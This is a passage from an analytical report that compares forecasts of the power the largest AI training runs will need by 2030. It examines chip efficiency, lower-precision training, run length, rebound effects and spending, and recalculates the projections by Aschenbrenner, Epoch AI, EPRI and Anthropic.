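With 16-bit numbers, Rubin is at best as efficient as the B200. Its efficiency gain over the H100 of four years earlier is only 5 to 12% a year. With 8-bit numbers, the gain over the H100 is 28 to 36% a year, close to EPRI's low rate. A developer that moved from 16-bit training on H100s to 8-bit training on Rubin would gain 52 to 62% a year, which matches or exceeds EPRI's high rate. The upper end of each range assumes that Rubin runs just as fast at its lower power setting, which is probably too optimistic.

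Nvidia (2026) reports that in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Rubin systems trained models up to twice as fast as systems using its previous generation of chips, Blackwell Ultra. In one test, which used 1,024 chips of each kind to train DeepSeek-V3, the Rubin system finished in 4.14 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Vera Rubin Completes DeepSeek-V3 Training Benchmark in 4.14 Minutes* (2026). These results show gains in speed, so they don't settle how much chip efficiency has improved. The gain per watt must be smaller, because a Rubin chip draws more power.

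*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gives a much larger figure, 30 times as much work per megawatt. Nvidia measured this on inference for AI coding agents, which depends heavily on memory and the handling of long inputs, so the figure doesn't carry over to training. EPRI made the same objection to Nvidia's earlier claim that the B200 was 25 times as efficient as the H100.

### Can the gain from smaller numbers be repeated?

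In August 2025 EPRI wrote that developers had trained most recent models with 16-bit numbers but would probably switch to 8-bit soon. DeepSeek had already used a mix of the two formats to train V3, and Nvidia had trained a model of its own in 8-bit. There is little public evidence about which formats developers chose for the frontier models of 2026.

Nvidia promoted its Blackwell generation of chips for training with 8-bit numbers and inference with 4-bit numbers, according to XPU.pub. For Rubin, it also advertises a 4-bit training speed, which is twice the 8-bit speed. Nvidia evidently expects some customers to train with 4-bit numbers, but that doesn't establish that any frontier developer has done so.

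Part of the doubling that EPRI attributes to lower precision may already have happened. The doubling counts as a future saving only if the training runs at the start of the forecast used 16-bit numbers. If xAI trained Grok 3 partly in 8-bit, for example, the 150 MW for that run already includes some of the benefit. EPRI also cautions that lower precision could make training less effective or leave more of a chip's speed unused, so the real gain might be less than double.

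A move to 4-bit training could repeat the gain. If developers completed both steps by 2030 and each doubled efficiency, the annual improvement would rise from EPRI's 33% to about 75%, and hardware would be 17 times as efficient after five years. A third step has little room, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values.

In the years after that, efficiency may grow more slowly than 33% a year once developers reach the smallest usable number format. Rubin is more than four times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, whereas the H100 is only twice as fast. Nvidia has probably devoted more of the chip to low-precision circuits, which it can't keep doing indefinitely.

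Physical limits are further away. EPRI cites an estimate that today's kind of processor could become 50 to 1,000 times as efficient. If efficiency improves 30% a year, even a 50-fold gain would take about 15 years. But progress can slow long before then. The efficiency of computers in general rose 55% a year from 1950 to 2000 and only about 30% a year afterward.

### What the forecasts hold fixed

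EPRI's rates apply only to the chips. EPRI assumes that training runs will keep achieving 30 to 40% of their hardware's theoretical speed, and that the power overhead of servers and buildings will stay the same relative to the chips' power use.

Utilization has the most room to improve, though by a factor of about 2.5 at most. EPRI expects better engineering to raise it and larger clusters to lower it, because chips in larger clusters spend more time waiting for data from each other. Failures also waste training time. According to Jouppi and colleagues, 97% of Google's training time was productive for Gemini 1.0, compared with 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5, which Google trained across several data centers.

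Servers roughly double the power the chips need, so eliminating that overhead would improve efficiency only as much as two or three years of ordinary chip progress. Nvidia's design for Rubin suggests some of this saving may be achievable. It allows 2.5 kilowatts per chip in total, at most 1.4 times the chip's own power, compared with Epoch AI's ratio of 2.44 for GB200 data centers. But Nvidia's figure is a design target and may not cover the same equipment as Epoch AI's.

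Cooling offers less room to save power. Across the industry, the ratio of facility power to IT power fell from 2.2 in 2010 to 1.55 in 2022, and it can't go below 1. Google's ratio averages 1.1, so it could save at most 9% of its facility power this way.

Vahdat reports that Google's data centers deliver six times as much computing per unit of electricity as they did five years ago, a gain of 43% a year that includes all these effects. This rate is about midway between EPRI's two rates, though it covers all of Google's computing.

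### How long a training run is worth continuing

Training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4x per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3x to 1.5x. Epoch AI fitted this trend to 38 models that were each among the five largest at release. Most recent runs of known length took around 100 days. The longest run EPRI found among recent large models was Falcon-180B's, at 180 days.

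A long run commits a developer to old technology. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a simple model. A developer must finish by a fixed date, T, and chooses a starting date, S. If the technology available at the start improves at a continuous rate g, the useful computing that each dollar buys is proportional to:

e^(gS) × (T − S)

Waiting for better technology raises the first term but lowers the second, because less time remains. The product is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years. A longer run would give a smaller product than one that started later and finished on the same day.

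Epoch AI's later estimate assumes that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year. As continuous rates, these are about 0.30 and 1.10. The limit on run length is the reciprocal of their sum, 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. The confidence interval is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.49x for chips instead of 1.35x shortens the limit only to 8 months.

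If runs keep getting 1.4x longer each year, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a version of the model in which developers can install new chips during the run as their budgets grow. With their original, slower estimate of algorithmic progress, this version gives a limit of 10.2 months.

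Developers don't seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a LessWrong post, tested the model on 95 past runs and found that developers used chips that were on average two and a half years old, which makes little sense if they were timing runs to get the best hardware. New chips also arrive only every year or two, so a delay of a few months often brings no benefit. A developer can also keep using the chips after the run ends, which makes a short run on many chips less wasteful than the model implies.

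The evidence supports the limit on run length better than the reasoning behind it. No run in the data lasted longer than six months, and extending the trend in each year's longest run gave 6.6 months for 2030. An Epoch AI researcher said that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to hold.

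EPRI's assumption that run length grows 10 to 20% a year is compatible with all of this. Starting from 100 days, growth of 15% a year gives 200-day runs in 2030, almost the same as the LessWrong extrapolation. If runs reached 8.6 months in 2027 and then stopped getting longer, average growth over the five years would be 21%, just above EPRI's range. The low end of the range is therefore right only if competition keeps runs well below the limit. That is plausible, since Vahdat writes that Google built the TPU 8t to cut the development time of frontier models from months to weeks.

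### Better chips at the same power

Aschenbrenner expected developers to use efficiency gains to run more compute at the same power, which economists call a rebound effect. This is most likely where electricity limits how much compute developers can run.

A fixed budget can have the same effect. At $20 billion to $28 billion per gigawatt, it buys about the same amount of power whether or not the chips are efficient. More efficient chips would then lower power demand only if they also cost more per watt.

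Efficiency and power have risen together in Google's hardware. Between 2017 and 2025, its largest TPU systems became 29 times as efficient, but their rated power rose 123-fold, so their peak performance rose about 3,600-fold. Large efficiency gains therefore don't guarantee lower power. The figures don't prove that efficiency caused the growth in power, because Google might have built larger systems even without better chips.

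In 2025, EPRI saw the large data centers then planned as some evidence that power was not the limit on training. Vahdat now calls power "a binding constraint" alongside chip supply, and Jouppi and colleagues write that designers value performance per watt more than performance for a given cost of ownership. Both describe data centers in general, and the largest sites of late 2026 had far more power than any known training run has used. A rebound is therefore more likely to matter for the multi-gigawatt runs of 2029 and 2030 than it has been for the largest runs so far.

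A rebound would not be enough to keep training compute on its past trend. At EPRI's rates for efficiency and run length, a developer limited to 5 GW could increase training compute by only 1.5x to 1.8x per year, and only if it regularly replaced its chips. Growth of 4.2x per year would still require more power.

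## How much each assumption contributes to the spread

The forecasts start from different training runs and end at different dates, so their headline figures aren't directly comparable. Measuring every forecast from the same recent run shows how fast power would have to grow for each to come true. The growth rates and recalculations below are original to this report and use the forecasters' inputs.

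### Growth from a common starting point

Growth in the table is measured from 150 MW in mid-2025, the upper estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released that July. If a forecaster named only a year, the calculation uses the middle of that year. For example, reaching Epoch AI's 6 GW in mid-2030 would require power to rise 40-fold in five years, or 2.1x per year. "Not used" means the forecaster reached the figure without that input. The table excludes statements about campuses or whole industries, such as OpenAI's.

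| Forecast | Power and target date | Sites | Implied power growth | Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Run-length growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 10 GW, 2028 | One cluster | 4.1x | 3.2x | One gain of 1.4x | None |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 100 GW, 2030 | One cluster, perhaps split | 3.7x | 3.2x | One gain of 1.4x | None |
| Epoch AI, August 2024, demand | 6 GW, mid-2030 | One or several | 2.1x | 4.1x | 1.41x | 1.20x |
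| Epoch AI, August 2024, supply | 8 GW (2 to 45), 2030 | Several | 2.2x (1.7x to 3.1x) | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| IFP, October 2024 | 5 GW, 2030 | Probably several | 2.0x | 5x | Not stated | At most 4.4 times longer in total |
| RAND, January 2025 | 8 GW, 2030 | One or several | 2.2x | Current trend | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 5 GW, 2027 | Several | 5.8x | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
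| Dean, 2025 | 1.8 GW, end of 2027 | Not stated | 2.7x | Set for each model | 1.22x | Set for each model |
| Epoch AI, supercomputer trend, 2025 | 9 GW, mid-2030 | One | 2.3x | Not used | Not used | Not used |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | 2 GW, 2027 | One | 3.7x | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | 5 GW, 2028 | One | 3.2x | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| EPRI, August 2025 | 4 to 16 GW, start of 2030 | One or several | 2.1x to 2.8x | 3.6x to 4.9x | 1.33x to 1.52x | 1.10x to 1.20x |
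| LessWrong comment, October 2025 | 2 GW, end of 2028 | Not stated | 2.1x | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 10 GW, end of 2030 | Not stated | 2.1x | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2030 requires power to grow 3.7x per year. The other forecasts, excluding the supply estimate, require between 2.0x and 2.8x, and most are close to the 2.2x that Epoch AI measured from 2018 to 2025. Over five years, the difference between growing 2.0x and 3.7x per year becomes a factor of 20.

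RAND's forecast looks less aggressive here than when it was published because the largest training run was already ahead of RAND's path. With each date taken as mid-year, RAND's two figures imply growth of 2.8x per year from about 44 MW in mid-2025. Grok 4 drew more than twice that, so slower growth would now be enough to reach 8 GW.

In public data, the power of the largest training run has grown little since mid-2025. Poleg's chart still put it at just over 100 MW in August 2026. If the record at the end of 2026 is 150 MW, power will have to grow 3.0x per year to reach 4 GW at the start of 2030, and 4.7x per year to reach 16 GW. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW would require 6.4x per year. An undisclosed larger run would lower all three rates.

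### Changing one input at a time

EPRI published a range for each of its inputs, which lets a reader change one and hold the others at their midpoints. If compute grows 4.2x per year, efficiency 1.42x and run length 1.15x, power grows 2.57x per year. Starting from the 100 MW in EPRI's main text, power reaches 11 GW after five years.

| Input changed | Range | Arithmetic | Change in the result | Power after five years |
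|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6x to 4.9x per year | (4.9 / 3.6)^5 | 4.7 times | 5 to 24 GW |
| Hardware efficiency | 1.33x to 1.52x per year | (1.52 / 1.33)^5 | 1.95 times | 8 to 16 GW |
| Run length | 1.10x to 1.20x per year | (1.20 / 1.10)^5 | 1.5 times | 9 to 14 GW |
| Starting power | 100 to 150 MW | 150 / 100 | 1.5 times | 11 to 17 GW |

Together, the four ranges give projections from 3 GW to 63 GW, a factor of about 21. The low end sets every input to the value that requires the least power, and the high end sets every input to the value that requires the most. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the spread is measured on a logarithmic scale. Compute accounts for 51%, efficiency for 22%, run length for 14% and starting power for 13%.

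This ranking depends on the range chosen for each assumption, and efficiency could matter as much as compute if its range were wider. Efficiency would improve 26% a year if chips followed the lowest published trend and developers never changed number formats, and 75% a year with full gains from both 8-bit and 4-bit training. After five years, a run would need 5.2 times as much power at the lower rate as at the higher one.

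The range for compute is also narrow if it is meant to cover a slowdown. If the largest run took a fixed share of the chip supply, its compute could grow 2.9x per year. After five years at that rate, it would use less than a sixth of the compute it would have used at 4.2x per year, and less than a sixth of the power if efficiency and run length were the same.

Run length could contribute less to the spread than the table's factor of 1.5. That factor applies in full only if developers set a fixed compute target and size the cluster to meet it.

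### Recalculating the 100 GW cluster

Aschenbrenner's cluster for 2030 has 100 million H100-equivalents, each needing 1 kilowatt. The recalculation keeps his number of chips and replaces his power figure with the 1.7 kilowatts that Epoch AI allowed for an H100 in 2024. Without any improvement, the cluster would need 170 GW. Six years of gains at EPRI's two rates reduce that a great deal:

- at 1.33x per year, efficiency rises 5.5-fold, and 170 / 5.5 is about 31 GW;
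- at 1.52x per year, efficiency rises 12.3-fold, and 170 / 12.3 is about 14 GW.

The higher rate behind the 14 GW figure includes a change from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. EPRI spread one doubling from that change over five years, so applying the rate for six years counts slightly more than one doubling. Counting exactly one doubling gives 15 GW. If the 100 million H100-equivalents already count each chip at its 8-bit speed, the doubling doesn't apply, and 31 GW is the better figure.

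Power use at real sites suggests that both figures may be too low. In June 2026 Colossus 2 needed about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling. Two years of improvement at 1.33x a year would have brought 1.7 kilowatts down to 0.96. Starting from Colossus 2, four more years at the same two rates gives 22 to 38 GW. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle campus at about 1.1 GW for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 kilowatts each, which would give 29 to 50 GW. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, so it is a poorer guide to the most efficient hardware. Still, none of these starting points gives a figure near 100 GW if efficiency improves at either rate.

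The remaining difference from Epoch AI's 6 GW comes from the number of chips. According to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, Epoch AI expected its 2030 run to need 20 million H100-equivalents. That is 0.3 kilowatts each, almost exactly the figure used in the 31 GW calculation. Aschenbrenner's cluster has five times as many chips, and he allowed 3.3 times as much power for each. These two differences explain the whole gap between 6 and 100 GW.

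The two forecasts agree on training compute. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, and Aschenbrenner's trend multiplies that by 10,000 between 2022 and 2030, which gives 2×10^29 FLOP, the size of Epoch AI's run. But he also multiplied the size of the cluster by 10,000. Epoch AI estimated that 100 million H100-equivalents could do a run of 9×10^29 FLOP, 4.5 times what his trend requires. A run on his trend would therefore need only 22 million, which would use about 7 GW at the lower efficiency rate.

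The rest of the spread has to come from spending. EPRI calculated that $371 billion of AI investment could pay for around 10 GW, or $37 billion per gigawatt. New Carlisle cost about $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt. At those prices, $1 trillion buys 27 to 31 GW. Aschenbrenner's budget and his number of chips are therefore consistent with each other and with a cluster of about 31 GW, but not with his figure of 100 GW.

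Aschenbrenner's forecast also depends on a developer being willing to spend roughly five times the cost of a 6 GW cluster, which would be about $190 billion to $220 billion. The forecast's compute is less extreme than its cost. Going from Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025 to 9×10^29 in mid-2030 takes growth of 4.5x per year, which is within EPRI's range.

### What 5 GW in 2028 requires

Anthropic published no inputs for its July 2025 projection, but the result implies a range of growth rates. Going from 150 MW to 5 GW is a 33-fold increase. Power would have to grow 4.1x per year to reach 5 GW at the start of 2028, 3.2x per year to reach it by the middle of the year, or 2.7x per year by the end.

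Several sets of inputs produce the middle rate:

| Compute growth | Efficiency growth | Run-length growth | Power growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9x | 1.33x | 1.15x | 3.2x |
| 5.0x | 1.42x | 1.10x | 3.2x |
| 4.2x | 1.33x | 1.00x | 3.2x |

The combination with no growth in run length requires the least growth in compute. It needs only the long-run compute trend, a low but ordinary rate of chip improvement, and runs that stay around 100 days because developers want to release models sooner. The 5.0x in another row is Epoch AI's current rate for frontier language models, with an interval of 4x to 6x. For the end of 2028, EPRI's midpoints for compute and efficiency are enough if run length grows 10% a year (4.2 / (1.42 × 1.10) = 2.7).

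Anthropic's July projection is therefore fast but doesn't depend on any unusual assumption. The March projection did depend on one, because reaching 5 GW by mid-2027 would require compute to grow 9.4x per year with the other two inputs at EPRI's midpoints.

Most of the acceleration in the July projection comes before the middle of 2027, when power reaches 2 GW after growing 3.7x per year. The step from 2 to 5 GW is 2.5x, slightly below EPRI's median. A separate Epoch AI figure supports the rise to 2 GW. In November 2025, Epoch AI wrote that the largest run in two years could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents if trends held. That run would need 3 GW at Colossus 2's 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, or 2 GW if efficiency improved 1.33x per year between June 2026 and the run.

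That range is higher than EPRI's 1 to 2 GW for the start of 2028, although Epoch AI prepared both figures. Counting from the chips in the largest recent clusters gives a higher estimate than extending a line fitted to many runs.

### Same numbers, different quantities

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasts refer to different things. The difference in target date matters most. At EPRI's growth rates, power rises 2.2- to 2.9-fold during 2030, a larger change than its whole range of efficiency assumptions produces. EPRI's 4 to 16 GW for January 2030 becomes 6 to 27 GW by the middle of the year, and the lower figure then matches the forecast Epoch AI made in 2024.

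Three assumptions account for the full 25-fold gap between 4 and 100 GW. The number of chips contributes a factor of 5, power per H100-equivalent a factor of 3.3, and the half-year difference in date a factor of 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, these make up about 50%, 37% and 13% of the gap.

How power is measured can affect a projection almost as much as EPRI's efficiency range does. If Anthropic's 5 GW meant average IT power, the run would need a site able to draw 8 to 9 GW at peak, including cooling. Anthropic described the figure as capacity, so it is unlikely to be an average, but it could still exclude cooling.

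A cluster can also be larger than any run on it. xAI trained Grok 3 on about half the chips that Colossus later held. If the largest run of 2030 used half of Aschenbrenner's recalculated cluster, it would draw 7 to 15 GW, within EPRI's range. Confusing one run with all training causes a bigger error, since EPRI cites a forecast that all the models trained in 2030 will together use around five times as much compute as the largest run.

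Forecasts for 2028 depend heavily on whether they assume a single site. The largest site in Epoch AI's data for that year is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW of IT power, whose users include OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) also lists an OpenAI Stargate site in New Mexico, projected to reach 1.75 GW in 2028. Including cooling, the two sites would total 4.8 to 5.6 GW. No single planned site could support a 5 GW run in 2028, but OpenAI might manage one across these two if Microsoft gave up its share of Fairwater and the network between the sites were fast enough. Epoch AI expects Stargate's US sites to exceed 9 GW in total by 2029.

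Epoch AI's 45 GW is an upper bound rather than a forecast. It is the top of the range for the power that one developer could gather, whether or not anyone would use it. Epoch AI also estimated an upper bound in its study of a national AI project, finding that the US government could bring a run of 3×10^29 FLOP forward from the end of the decade to the end of 2027. As a share of GDP, the project would cost less per year than NASA did during the Apollo program. Starting from Grok 4, compute would have to grow about 13x per year, three times the trend.

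The forecasts for 2028 would still differ with better definitions. For the middle of that year, EPRI's forecast is 1.3 to 3.3 GW, RAND's is up to 1 GW in one location and Anthropic's is 5 GW. The LessWrong comment predicted 2 GW for the end of the year, which is still below Anthropic's mid-year figure.

Projections for 2030 disagree mainly about how much money a developer will spend. At $32 billion to $37 billion per gigawatt, a 4 GW cluster would cost $130 billion to $150 billion and a 16 GW cluster $510 billion to $590 billion. The 4 GW cluster would cost about four times what Colossus 2 had cost by June 2026, and the 16 GW cluster about fifteen times what Colossus 2 had cost. To have the 16 GW cluster running by 2030, a developer would have to commit most of the money by 2028.
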